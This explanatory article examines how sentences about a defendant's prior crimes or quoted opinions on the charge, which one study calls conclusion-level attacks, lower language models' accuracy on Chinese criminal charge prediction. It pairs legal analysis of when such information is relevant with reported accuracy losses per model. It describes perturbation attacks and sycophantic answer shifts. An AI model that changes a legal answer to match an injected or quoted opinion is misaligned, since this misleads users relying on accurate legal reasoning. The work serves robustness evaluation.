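# How prior convictions and quoted opinions change the legal predictions of language models

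## What is a conclusion-level perturbation of a legal prediction?

A conclusion-level perturbation adds a sentence to a legal question that points to a particular answer but leaves the law and the facts of the case unchanged. Like any perturbation, it is a controlled change that an experimenter makes to see whether a language model's answer changes too. The question may be one of charge prediction, which means naming the crime that a description of facts amounts to. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Chinese criminal cases with several kinds of perturbation, and they call this kind a conclusion-level attack. "Perturbation" is the more useful word because the same sentences appear in real case files, where nobody intends an attack.

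An invented case shows how little has to change.

> Zhao asked a jeweller's assistant for a gold bracelet worth 12,000 yuan and tried it on. While the assistant was fetching a second bracelet, Zhao slipped out of the shop wearing the first. Did Zhao commit theft or fraud?

The answer is theft. The next version has a prior-crime sentence, a statement that the defendant earlier committed a named crime:

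> [The same facts.] Zhao had previously committed fraud. Did Zhao commit theft or fraud?

The last has an opinion sentence, a statement that some person thinks a named charge is correct:

> [The same facts.] A lawyer thought that Zhao committed fraud. Did Zhao commit theft or fraud?

Hu and colleagues added a sentence to each case that gave someone's opinion of the crime, attributed variously to a pupil, a layperson, a law student, a lawyer or a judge. The added sentence does not change the correct charge. The opinion always named a confusable charge, meaning a wrong charge that legal professionals could mistake for the right one. Ten graduate law students annotated the cases to list these charges. In one example, a factory worker breaks safety rules and a conveyor belt catches fire. The right charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and the confusable charge is arson.

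Zhao's case could be mistaken for fraud because Zhao deceived the assistant by posing as a customer. Chinese lawyers usually separate fraud from theft by asking whether the deceived person disposed of the property, that is, gave it up. The assistant let Zhao try the bracelet on for a moment but never gave it up, so the usual test makes this theft. Wang's article on disposal, *论诈骗罪中的财产处分行为*, describes it as the core of fraud in current Chinese theory and as what settles the relation between fraud and theft. Wang would relax the test by dropping the requirement that victims know they are giving something up and asking only whether their act led directly to the transfer. The case seems to be theft on that test too, since Zhao still had to walk out with the bracelet.

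The right charge is less clear when someone secretly replaces a shop's payment QR code with their own and collects the customers' payments. Shi and Li (2025), in *盗骗交织型犯罪界分*, an article in the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper, report that similar cases of this kind sometimes end in different charges. Theft and fraud also have different thresholds, so the choice between them can decide whether there is a crime at all. Fu (2022), in *A Challenge to the Theory of Fraud in QR Code Cases*, argues for theft. If a prompt about a swapped code included a lawyer's view that it was fraud, a model that followed that view would not obviously be wrong, because the charge is disputed. A fair test needs cases with a clear answer, like the bracelet case.

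### Charge, guilt and sentence

A model can choose theft over fraud without deciding whether Zhao is guilty. Under Article 200 of China's Criminal Procedure Law, as the National People's Congress (2018) revised it, a court must convict, acquit because the defendant is innocent under the law, or acquit because the evidence is insufficient. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) asks a model about guilt in stages: whether the conduct has the elements of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and whether the defendant has the capacity to bear responsibility. Hu and colleagues leave out nearly all of these steps. Their question offers the right charge and three that are easily confused with it, in random order, with no option to acquit.

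Conduct can even fit the description of a crime without being one. In a guiding case, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), China's highest prosecuting body, explained that conduct amounting to "multiple thefts" is not a crime if the circumstances are significantly minor and the harm is minimal. A charge predictor that answered "theft" on such facts would get the outcome wrong, even though "theft" was the right choice from a list of crimes.

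Predicting the sentence is a separate task from predicting the charge. *MultiJustice* (2025), a dataset of Chinese cases with several defendants or several charges, uses separate prompts for the charges, the months of imprisonment, and both together. The scoring instructions in *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests models on writing whole judgments, likewise collect the charges of conviction and exclude sentencing factors and types of punishment. Separating the tasks matters especially for prior-crime sentences, because an earlier conviction can lawfully lengthen a prison term without affecting whether the new conduct was theft or fraud.

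### Rule, facts and conclusion

In the textbook account, at least, a judge reaches the charge through a legal syllogism, reasoning from a legal rule (the major premise) and the facts (the minor premise) to a conclusion. *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, by Deng, Pei and colleagues, sets out 11,239 Chinese criminal cases in this form. The steps are to find the relevant article of the criminal law, restate the facts as elements of a crime, explain how the article applies, and then give the charge and the penalty. In the paper's worked example, a cardholder overdrew a credit card by 18,060 yuan and did not repay. The major premise is Article 196, on credit card fraud, and the minor premise is the overdraft.

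The elements in the second step come from a Chinese doctrine on which every crime has four.

| Element | Meaning | The bracelet | The credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person who commits the act and can bear criminal responsibility | Zhao, assuming a sane adult | The cardholder |
| Subjective aspect | That person's state of mind towards the act and its result | Zhao meant to keep the bracelet | The cardholder knew of the overdraft and refused to repay |
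| Object | The social relationship that the criminal law protects and the act violates | The jeweller's ownership of its goods | The security of the bank's property |
| Objective aspect | The outward act, with its time, place and consequences | Slipping out of the shop with the bracelet | Spending the money on the card in May 2008 |

"Object" here is a legal term for the interest that a crime violates, not the item taken, which in this case is the bracelet. Theft and fraud share most of the elements in the table. Anyone who can commit one can commit the other, both violate somebody's property rights, and in both the offender means to take what belongs to another. They differ in the objective aspect, which is how the property changed hands.

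In the syllogism for Zhao, *E*(*x*) means "conduct *x* has the four elements of theft", *T*(*x*) means "*x* is theft", and *a* is what Zhao did in the shop.

- Major premise: for every *x*, if *E*(*x*) then *T*(*x*).
- Minor premise: *E*(*a*).
- Conclusion: *T*(*a*).

"Zhao had previously committed fraud" appears in neither premise, and adding it as a third does not change the conclusion, because a valid deduction stays valid when premises are added. Real legal rules have exceptions, so a new fact can sometimes defeat a conclusion that looked secure, but neither an earlier fraud nor a lawyer's opinion is an exception to the rule on theft. Replacing the four elements with another scheme does not make either one relevant. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses a Chinese framework whose tiers include objective unlawfulness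 and subjective culpability, and an opinion about the right charge belongs in neither.

Hu and colleagues perturbed each part of the syllogism separately. To perturb the major premise in Zhao's case, an experimenter would paste in Article 266, on fraud, with a note that the model may refer to it, although Article 264, on theft, governs. A competent judge would compare Article 266 with the facts and disregard it.

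Perturbing the minor premise means changing the wording of the facts. An experimenter might replace "slipped out" with a synonym or add a line about the setting. Hu and colleagues tried a fine day, a stormy day and "a dark night, a perfect time for murder". They also added elements of an easily confused crime to the facts, which requires care because the additions can change which crime was committed. If the facts also said that the assistant believed a lie about payment and let Zhao take the bracelet home for good, the case would really be fraud.

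A conclusion-level perturbation avoids that danger. The article and the events in the shop stay the same, and the new sentence names an answer. The prior-crime sentence does add a fact, but one about Zhao's history. Hu and colleagues found that this level disrupted the models they tested more than the other two did. The boundaries between the levels are a little loose, though. The researchers classify a reworded question, along the lines of "did the defendant commit fraud or another crime?", as a perturbation of the major premise, although it also presents the model with a wrong answer.

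### Forecasting a court and applying the law

"Prediction" is an awkward name for this work because people use it for two tasks. Forecasting means estimating what a court will do, or did. Adjudicating means working out what the law requires on given facts. The usual authority for the first sense is the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that the law amounts to prophecies of what courts will do. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) repeats the standard comparison of Holmes's lawyer with a weather forecaster. It concludes from this comparison that prediction should focus on judges, and potentially on their whims, and treat the statute as a mere surrogate.

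A forecaster may use any information that correlates with the outcome, as long as it is available before the decision. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that earlier researchers forecast decisions partly from the identities of the judges and lawyers, which no judge could cite as a reason for deciding. But many forecasters have used information that becomes available only with the decision. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions, which found that only 12 actually did. A common fault was using the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict.

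Suppose now that the person who thinks Zhao committed fraud is the prosecutor, and that Zhao has pleaded guilty. Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law the court should then generally follow the prosecutors on both crime and sentence. Such cases are the bulk of the system: Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, put cases under China's plea leniency procedure at 87% of criminal cases. So a sensible forecaster who learns the prosecutor's view will raise the estimated chance of a fraud conviction:

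P(court finds fraud | facts, prosecutor favours fraud) > P(court finds fraud | facts).

An adjudicator should decide the charge based on the rule and the facts, not the prosecutor's opinion. Article 201 allows for this by making an exception when the crime charged differs from the one established at trial.

How an experiment should be read depends on whether its prompt asks the model to adjudicate the case or to forecast the court's decision. Hu and colleagues instruct the model to determine the crime "based on the facts of the case", which is a request to adjudicate. The prompt in *MultiJustice* tells the model to simulate a judge and predict the charges, which could mean either. A shift towards a prosecutor's opinion would be easier to justify under the second wording, because the opinion may help to forecast the decision. Accuracy scores alone would not show which task the model was performing,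 because researchers commonly mark both kinds of answer against the charge in the court's actual judgment.

### Anchoring, authority, sycophancy and distraction

If a model changes its answer about Zhao, several explanations are possible. Researchers borrow most of the names for these explanations from the study of human judgment.

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate or judgment towards a value or answer presented beforehand. Wu and Lin describe it among prosecutors in Shanghai, who see a computer's recommended sentence first and then find it very hard to depart from, even when the case calls for it. Authority bias means giving a claim more weight than the task warrants because of its source's status. The two easily overlap, and Wu and Lin's prosecutors show both, since they also treat the computer's recommendation as authoritative when that is not always justified. Sycophancy is a model's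 tendency to agree with a stated view at the expense of accuracy. Plain distraction occurs when irrelevant text makes the answer worse, whatever its content.

A prior-crime sentence could anchor the model, because the word "fraud" appears in the prompt before the model answers, and it could also distract the model. It is unlikely to trigger authority bias or sycophancy, because it quotes nobody and gives no opinion about the present charge. It also suggests that a person who defrauded someone before has probably done it again, an inference that none of the four terms covers.

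An opinion sentence could trigger sycophancy, authority bias, distraction and anchoring. Sycophancy is the doubtful one, because the word usually refers to agreement with the user, and here the user only reports what a lawyer thought. It fits best if the model treats the quoted view as one the user wants confirmed. Changing the speaker from a pupil to a judge while keeping the charge the same helps test for authority bias, and adding a remark about the weather, which names no charge, helps test for distraction. The wrong answers also help separate distraction from anchoring, since distraction should scatter them over the confusable charges and anchoring should concentrate them on the charge in the added sentence.

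### How such sentences reach a model in practice

Courts already use language models, though more often for research and drafting than for choosing a charge. China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024 (Sprick 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court has a system that covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, and courts in dozens more cities are due to get it (Zheng, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). In the United States, 112 of 502 federal judges replied to a survey about AI. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and legal research was the most common purpose (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). AI has a larger role in some private arbitration,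 such as an American Arbitration Association service in which the AI leads and a human reviews its output (Suttle 2026, *Judge Dread?*).

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen where the judge first reaches a decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The model starts from the judge's conclusion by design, so its reasons are poor evidence that the conclusion was right.

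Sentences about prior crimes and other people's opinions can also enter a case file through ordinary legal procedure. Under Articles 172 and 173 of the Criminal Procedure Law, Chinese prosecutors receive a case with a recommendation to prosecute, and they must record the opinions of the defence lawyer and the victim and attach any written ones to the file. If the suspect pleads guilty, those opinions also cover the name of the suspected crime. Under Article 176, the file then goes to the court. Investigators have good reason to record earlier crimes too, because the law, as translated by China Justice Observer, requires them to arrest a suspect who has intentionally committed a crime before, if there is evidence of the current crime and the suspect faces imprisonment. A clerk who pastes the whole file into a language model and asks for the charge may well include a prior-crime sentence and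 several opinion sentences without noticing.

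## When does the law treat earlier crimes and other people's opinions as irrelevant?

Hu and colleagues base their prior-crime sentences on the claim that, under Chinese criminal law, earlier crimes "have no impact on the current criminal judgment", so a model should ignore them. They cite no article for this. The claim is right about charge prediction but too broad for Chinese criminal law as a whole. An earlier crime can lengthen an offender's sentence or make an otherwise minor act criminal, and for at least one offence, earlier punishment helps to decide which crime the act is.

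### Earlier crimes in Chinese law

Under Article 3 of China's Criminal Law, courts convict people of acts that the law expressly defines as crimes, and the definitions mostly concern the act itself. Article 264 covers stealing a fairly large amount of property, stealing repeatedly, stealing from a home, stealing while carrying a weapon, and picking pockets. Article 266 covers defrauding someone of a fairly large amount. Neither article mentions an earlier crime of a different kind, so the bracelet case is still a theft.

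The earlier fraud may well affect the sentence. Article 65 defines a recidivist as someone who, within five years of finishing a prison sentence, commits another crime that deserves imprisonment. The court must punish the new crime more heavily, but the rule excludes negligent crimes and offenders under 18. Article 66 removes the five-year limit for people who repeatedly commit crimes involving state security, terrorism or organised crime. Recidivists cannot receive a suspended sentence (Article 74) or parole (Article 81).

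Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013) gives the thresholds as 1,000 yuan for a "large" sum, 30,000 for a "huge" one and 300,000 for the top band, though provinces may set theirs somewhat higher. The bracelet Zhao stole was worth 12,000 yuan, so the theft falls in the lowest band, which carries up to three years in prison. If Zhao left prison two years ago after serving a term for fraud, and the new theft also deserves prison, Article 65 requires a heavier sentence within that band. If the fraud led only to a fine, or to a prison term that ended ten years ago, Article 65 does not apply. The sentence "Zhao had previously committed fraud" doesn't specify the punishment or when it ended, so it doesn't establish whether Article 65 applies.

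An earlier crime can also determine whether a later act is a crime at all. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate issue joint interpretations on how courts should apply the Criminal Law. Article 2 of their 2013 interpretation on theft allows a court to halve the minimum amount for the crime if, among other situations, the defendant has been criminally punished for theft before or received an administrative penalty for theft within the past year. Suppose the local minimum is 1,000 yuan and someone steals goods worth 700 yuan. That is normally too little for a crime, but it can be enough if the thief has an earlier conviction for theft. A conviction for fraud would make no difference, because this rule covers only earlier thefts.

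Bai and Zhuang (2022) explain in the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper that three thefts within two years count as "multiple theft" under Article 3 of the same interpretation. They write that this form of the offence is meant to make up for the weakness of a test based only on the amount stolen. So here the earlier thefts are part of the present crime. The Supreme People's Procuratorate was still citing Article 3 in January 2026, in its guiding case on thefts too minor to punish.

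For embezzlement by officials, a much wider range of past crimes counts. Under a 2016 interpretation, reprinted in the bar-exam collection *2025刑法主观题常考立法解释和司法解释汇总* (2025), embezzlement normally becomes a crime at 30,000 yuan. The minimum falls to 10,000 yuan in some circumstances, including when the official has previously been prosecuted for any intentional crime. Such a prosecution also halves the amounts at which the two higher sentencing bands begin, from 200,000 to 100,000 yuan and from 3 million to 1.5 million yuan.

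An earlier prosecution for fraud can make a later embezzlement criminal. An official who embezzles 20,000 yuan through a false expense claim, with no other aggravating circumstance, commits criminal embezzlement if they have already been prosecuted for fraud, but not if they have no record. Fraud is also a confusable charge here, because embezzlement includes using one's office to obtain public property by deception. The prior-crime sentence would then be legally relevant, but it would support a charge of embezzlement rather than fraud.

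Tax evasion works the other way round, since the law starts from liability and lets first offenders avoid prosecution. (The provision is Article 201 of the Criminal Law, not Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which covers guilty pleas.) Taxpayers are exempt if they pay the tax and late fees after an official demand and have received an administrative penalty. They lose this exemption if, within the past five years, they have had a criminal punishment for tax evasion or at least two administrative penalties for it. Xiong (2019), in *逃税罪初犯免责*, recalls the public's surprise that a film star who had evaded more than 100 million yuan could avoid prosecution by paying, and proposes a cap on the amount. Two people who file identical false returns can thus face different outcomes because of their past, even though both evaded tax.

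Similarly, Article 153 makes it a crime to smuggle again after two administrative penalties for smuggling within a year, even if the unpaid duty is below the usual minimum.

The clearest exception for charge prediction is a public-order crime called "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Under a 2013 interpretation in the same collection, beating or threatening someone in a family, neighbourhood or debt dispute is generally not this crime. It can be if the authorities have already stepped in or punished the person, who then carries on and disrupts public order. In a case about a fight between neighbours, an earlier penalty could therefore make this charge correct when it would otherwise be wrong. The penalty has to concern this sort of conduct in the dispute, so a general criminal record would not be enough.

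### The inference from character to conduct

In American and English courts, the prosecution usually names the charge before the trial, and the jury decides whether the evidence proves it. The rules on earlier crimes therefore govern what the jury may hear about them and what it may infer from them.

These rules can exclude a criminal record even when it is relevant. Under Rule 402 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise (GovInfo, 2023). Rule 404 is one such exception. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character because "it is said to weigh too much with the jury".

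Rule 404 forbids a two-step inference. A juror hears that Zhao once committed fraud, infers that Zhao is dishonest, and from that infers that Zhao acted dishonestly in the jeweller's shop. Rule 404(a) bars evidence of a person's character as proof that the person acted in accordance with it on a particular occasion, and Rule 404(b) extends the bar to evidence of other crimes. A court may still admit evidence of other crimes for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, plan, knowledge, identity or the absence of a mistake.

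Suppose Zhao admits leaving with the bracelet but blames absent-mindedness. If Zhao had also left two other shops with unpaid goods that month, prosecutors could offer those incidents as proof of intent. If Zhao denies being there, and the thief used an unusual trick that Zhao had used before, the trick could help to identify Zhao. The mere fact that Zhao once committed fraud would show neither intent nor identity. But the two other incidents make absent-mindedness unlikely partly because people tend to repeat themselves, which is close to the reasoning that the rule forbids.

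*Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, notes that in practice courts admit evidence of other crimes under Rule 404(b) every day, and that it is the most frequently cited rule of evidence. A 2020 amendment strengthened the prosecutor's duty to give notice of such evidence. The drafting committee also restored the phrase "other crimes, wrongs, or acts" to make clear that the rule does not cover the acts charged, according to a report that U.S. Courts published.

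American law also has exceptions. Rules 413 to 415 allow evidence of similar acts in cases of sexual assault and child molestation. Congress adopted these rules in 1994 without going through the usual rule-making process, according to Federal Evidence Review. Under Rule 405(b), a party may prove specific past acts when a person's character is an essential element of a charge or defence. A conviction can also be an element of the crime, as in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), where the defendant was charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The jury had to know that he had a felony conviction, but the Supreme Court held that it should not have learned that the crime was an assault, because he had offered to admit the conviction.

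Rule 609 also allows a party to use an earlier conviction to attack a witness's credibility. If Zhao testifies, the court must admit an earlier fraud conviction, because fraud involves a false statement. The court must admit other felony convictions only if their value as evidence outweighs the harm to the defendant. Stricter limits apply once ten years have passed since the conviction or release from prison, whichever is later. The jury may use the conviction to decide whether to believe Zhao's story about absent-mindedness, but not to conclude that a person who committed fraud probably also stole the bracelet.

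England and Wales are more permissive. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 replaced a general exclusion of such evidence with what its explanatory notes call an "inclusionary approach". Section 98 defines evidence of bad character as evidence of misconduct, or of a disposition towards it, apart from evidence about the alleged offence itself or its investigation. Such evidence about a defendant is admissible only through one of seven "gateways" in section 101:

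- all parties agree to it;
- the defendant introduces it;
- the court or jury needs it to understand the rest of the evidence;
- it bears on an important matter that the prosecution and the defendant dispute;
- it has substantial value on an important matter that the defendant and a co-defendant dispute;
- it corrects a false impression that the defendant has given;
- the defendant has attacked another person's character.

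The gateway for matters between defendant and prosecution admits much of the evidence that Rule 404 excludes. Under section 103, those matters include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, unless the propensity makes guilt no more likely. Prosecutors can show propensity with a conviction for an offence of the same description or in the same official category. The theft category, set by a 2004 order, includes robbery, burglary and handling stolen goods, but not fraud. An earlier theft would therefore be easier to use against Zhao than an earlier fraud. To use the fraud, prosecutors would need a further argument, perhaps that it and the offence charged both involved posing as a customer.

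If the defendant objects, the court must exclude evidence offered through this gateway when it would make the trial too unfair, and it must consider how long ago the earlier events happened. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal added that prosecutors should not use bad character simply to bolster a weak case. Under an older, narrower rule that still applies, earlier convictions can help to prove that a person charged with handling stolen goods knew the goods were stolen, as the Crown Prosecution Service explains in *Bad Character Evidence*.

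All these uses help a court find out what happened or what the defendant knew or intended. In a charge-prediction question, the description normally settles those matters already. Even an English jury allowed to consider Zhao's propensity to steal would use it to decide whether Zhao took the bracelet deliberately. That propensity would not help the jury decide whether the assistant gave up the bracelet, which is what separates theft from fraud.

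### Opinions on facts and opinions on the law

Hu and colleagues also hold that a model should disregard other people's opinions about the charge and reason from the facts alone. Courts take much the same view of such opinions, but they routinely rely on opinions about facts. Someone has to value the bracelet, for example, and its value can determine whether taking it was a crime. Under Article 18 of the Criminal Law, people whose mental illness left them unable to understand or control their acts are not criminally responsible if a formal assessment confirms this.

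In the United States, Rule 702 requires a party offering expert opinion to show that, more likely than not, the expert's specialist knowledge will help the jury, the opinion has a sufficient basis in fact, and the expert has applied reliable methods reliably. Rule 704 allows experts to address an issue that the jury must decide, but not to dictate the verdict. The drafters' note gives the example of a person who made a will. A lawyer may not simply ask a witness whether the person had the capacity to make a will, but may ask whether the person understood what property they had and who would naturally inherit it. The jury can use that answer to apply the legal test itself.

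In criminal cases, Rule 704(b) forbids experts to say whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The Supreme Court read this rule narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Diaz had driven drugs across the border and denied knowing about them, and an agent testified that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. The Court allowed the testimony because the agent had given no opinion about Diaz in particular.

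Rule 701 is stricter for ordinary witnesses, whose opinions must come from what they perceived and must not depend on specialist knowledge. In China, Article 88 of the Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation of the Criminal Procedure Law similarly excludes witnesses' guesses, comments and inferences unless everyday experience shows them to be accurate. The shop assistant could therefore testify that Zhao seemed to be in a hurry, but a court would give no weight to the assistant's view that this was fraud. "A lawyer thought that Zhao committed fraud" has another defect in an English court, because it reports something said outside the courtroom. Under section 114 of the 2003 Act, such a statement is admissible as evidence of what it asserts only if a statutory provision or a surviving common-law rule admits it, all parties agree, or the interests of justice require it.

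Lawyers tell courts what they think the charge should be, but they argue for it, and a judge should follow an argument for its reasons. If Zhao's prosecutor argued that the assistant had given up control of the bracelet by letting Zhao try it on, the judge could check that claim against the facts. The opinion sentences used in the experiments give no reasons for a judge to check.

An official's role can give their opinion more weight. After a guilty plea, a Chinese court should generally accept the prosecutors' charge, with the exceptions mentioned earlier. Without a plea, the prosecutors' charge does not bind the court. Under Article 295 of the 2021 interpretation, if the evidence proves the facts but the charge is wrong, the court convicts based on the law and the facts it has found.

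"A judge thought that Zhao committed fraud" is harder to classify because its relevance depends on which judge held the opinion. If the trial judge held it and the case is now on appeal, Article 233 of China's Criminal Procedure Law requires the higher court to review both the facts and the law in full. American appeal courts also decide questions of law afresh, though they usually defer to the trial court on the facts. But the opinion might come from a higher court whose ruling binds the judge hearing the case, or in China from the court's own judicial committee, a group of senior judges who discuss difficult cases. Article 185 requires the judges hearing the case to carry out that committee's decision. A prompt that mentions only "a judge" gives no reason to assume any of these circumstances, so the model's prediction should rest on the facts.

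### What counts for charge, guilt and sentence

In the table, "relevant" means that a court may ordinarily consider the information, and "conditional" means that it may do so only in the circumstances listed in the last column.

| Information | Charge | Guilt | Sentence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier crime that the law on the present offence does not mention | Irrelevant | Conditional | Conditional | Guilt: it helps to prove a disputed fact or bears on credibility. Sentence: a rule such as Article 65 applies |
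| Earlier crime or penalty that the law on the present offence does mention | Conditional | Relevant | Conditional | Charge: it separates two crimes, as with picking quarrels. Sentence: a sentencing rule also refers to it |
| Expert opinion on a fact | Conditional | Relevant | Relevant | Charge: the fact separates two crimes |
| Witness's account of what happened | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | |
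| Layperson's or lawyer's bare view of the charge | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | |
| Chinese prosecutors' proposal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The defendant has pleaded guilty and no exception applies |
| Lower court's ruling in the same case | Irrelevant | Conditional | Conditional | The appeal court owes deference on the point |
| Binding decision of a higher court or judicial committee | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | |

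The template "The perpetrator had previously committed [confusable charge]" normally belongs in the first row. If *F* stands for a description that settles every element of the crime, the charge depends on *F* alone:

P(theft | *F*, earlier fraud) = P(theft | *F*).

The equation can fail when the description leaves out a fact that separates the charges. Suppose the file on Zhao omits whether the assistant agreed to let the bracelet leave the shop. If Zhao had committed an earlier fraud by talking another assistant into agreeing to the same thing, the details might make fraud somewhat more likely this time. An English court might admit those details. Under Rule 404, an American court could admit them only for a purpose other than showing character. China's Criminal Procedure Law has no counterpart to that rule. But the template gives only the name of the earlier crime, which is very weak evidence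 of what the assistant agreed to.

The correct answer could also change where the law refers to the defendant's past. In the fight between neighbours, "had previously committed the crime of picking quarrels" might mean that the defendant had already been punished for the same dispute, which could make picking quarrels the right charge this time. In the embezzlement case, a record can change the correct answer from no crime to embezzlement. Hu and colleagues could not detect that change because their questions did not allow "no crime" as an answer.

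Finally, "had previously committed fraud" leaves open whether a court convicted Zhao of it. The fraud may never have come to trial, and if prosecutors charged it together with the theft, the court could convict Zhao of both and combine the penalties under Article 69 of the Criminal Law. The experiment's prompt asks which crime the defendant "may be guilty of", and the prior-crime sentence appears at the end of the case facts, so "fraud" would be a defensible answer if the question is read literally. Most lawyers would still understand the question to be about the bracelet, especially since it allows only one answer. The wording "A court convicted Zhao of fraud in 2012, and Zhao has served the sentence" would remove the ambiguity.

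## What happened when such sentences were added to Chinese criminal cases?

All five language models that Hu and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a case included a sentence that mentioned a prior crime or stated an opinion. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than two-fifths of the original accuracy, depending on the model and the sentence. The study appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, but its models date from 2023 and 2024 and include OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA3, and ChatGLM3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. These three are long out of date, so the results are best read as a record of how older models performed.

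### The cases and the questions

Hu and colleagues took 3,323 cases from LEVEN and 15,806 from CAIL2018, two public collections of Chinese criminal judgments. Both draw on the website where Chinese courts publish their decisions and keep only the part of each judgment that describes the facts.

*LEVEN* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) was originally created to train software that detects events in legal documents. It contains fact descriptions of 50 to 2,500 characters, drawn from a sample of 200 judgments for each common charge and every available judgment for the rare ones. In one example, a driver hits a pedestrian at night, moves him away from the scene and leaves him under a bridge, where he bleeds to death. The case starts as a traffic offence, but abandoning the victim to die makes it intentional homicide. A prior-crime sentence for this case might say that the driver had previously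 committed a traffic offence, which would sound natural but suggest the wrong charge.

CAIL2018 is far larger, with over 2.6 million cases, each with a single defendant. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) report in *CAIL2018* that the ten most common of its 202 charges cover 79% of the cases, and the ten rarest only 0.12%. Unless a researcher corrects for this imbalance, accuracy on such a collection mostly reflects how well a model handles a few common crimes. The figures below are for LEVEN, where the sampling gives rare charges more weight. Hu and colleagues put their CAIL2018 results in a supplement.

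Using only the facts section suits this experiment because it excludes most information about the defendant's criminal record, which a Chinese judgment usually gives near the beginning, with the name and date of birth. The court also writes the facts after deciding what happened, so they leave few gaps for an added sentence to fill. But by then the court has also decided the charge and probably describes the events in terms that fit it, so the original questions may be easier than ones based on a police file.

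Of the four options, the charge in the court's judgment counted as correct. The prior-crime sentence came at the end of the facts. There were five opinion sentences, one for each speaker from the pupil to the judge.

### Measuring the loss

Hu and colleagues measured the damage with the performance drop ratio, the share of the original accuracy that a perturbation removes:

performance drop ratio = 1 − (accuracy after the perturbation ÷ original accuracy).

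In one test on the 3,323 LEVEN cases, ChatGLM3's accuracy fell from 0.734 to 0.497. This is a drop of 23.7 percentage points, or about 790 fewer correct answers, and a relative loss of 32.3%.

The measure, called the "performance drop rate", comes from *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark that tests language models on altered prompts. The rate is relative because accuracy on the original prompts varies widely between models and tasks. A loss of 23.7 points is about a quarter of the accuracy of a model that starts at 0.90, but nearly half that of a model that starts at 0.50. A negative rate means that altering the prompt raised accuracy.

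ChatGLM3's 32.3% loss was much smaller than it would have been if the model had guessed at random or always chosen the charge in the added sentence. With four options, random guessing would score about 0.25, which is 66% below ChatGLM3's starting score of 0.734. Always choosing the charge in the added sentence would make every answer wrong, a loss of 100%.

The ratio doesn't show every change, because answers that went from wrong to right offset those that went from right to wrong. At least 32.3% of ChatGLM3's correct answers must have become wrong.

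### How much accuracy each sentence cost

The table gives the losses of the least and most affected of the five models. For comparison, the last row gives the losses from a major-premise perturbation in which the reworded question names a wrong charge.

| Perturbation | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-crime sentence | 1.6% (GPT-3.5) | 36.4% (LLaMA3) |
| Opinion sentence, pupil | 8.5% | 37.7% |
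| Opinion sentence, column headed "judge" | 19.3% | 44.2% |
| Question that names a wrong charge | 10.7% | 27.0% |

The models differed most over the prior-crime sentence, which barely changed GPT-3.5's accuracy but cut LLaMA3's by more than a third. The pupil's opinion of the charge lowered every model's accuracy by at least 8.5%, and GPT-3.5's drop was at least five times its drop from the prior-crime sentence. One possible reason is that a model that tracks which event the question concerns can exclude the prior-crime sentence because it is clearly about the past, but has less reason to exclude an opinion about the present case.

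For at least one model, it mattered whose opinion was quoted. The model that lost only 8.5% of its accuracy to the pupil's opinion must have lost at least 19.3% to the one in the "judge" column, since no model lost less than that. The speaker seems to matter less at the other end of the range, where the largest loss rose from 37.7% to 44.2%. A model that loses over a third of its accuracy to a pupil's opinion is clearly influenced by opinions that carry no legal authority. The losses also don't rise steadily with the speaker's legal standing, as they should if the models simply gave more weight to better-qualified people.

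Hu and colleagues conclude that conclusion-level attacks are the most effective of the three kinds. This is a reasonable summary of the overall pattern, but it does not hold for every model and attack. Every model lost at least 10.7% to the reworded question, including GPT-3.5, which lost only 1.6% to the prior-crime sentence. The model that lost 8.5% to the pupil's opinion also lost more to the reworded question.

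### How far does naming a charge explain the effect?

All four perturbations in the table draw attention to a wrong charge. The reworded question does little more than that. It gives no opinion and reports no earlier crime, yet it still lowered the models' scores by between 10.7% and 27.0%. Naming a charge could therefore account for a good part of the drop seen with the other perturbations.

The original question already lists the wrong charge among its four options, so the mere appearance of that charge cannot explain the effect. In Zhao's case, the prompt contains "fraud" with or without the added sentence. The added sentence singles out that option by mentioning it again.

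The effect of singling out an option also varies by model. GPT-3.5 lost at least 10.7% when the question singled one out, but only 1.6% when a sentence about the defendant's past did. LLaMA3 lost 36.4% with the prior-crime sentence, while no model lost more than 27.0% with the reworded question. LLaMA3 therefore seems to have treated the earlier crime as a reason to choose the charge, or at least as a stronger prompt than the question. The comparison is imperfect because the two changes also differ in their position and apparent speaker. Asking whether Zhao committed fraud "or another crime" suggests which answer the questioner expects.

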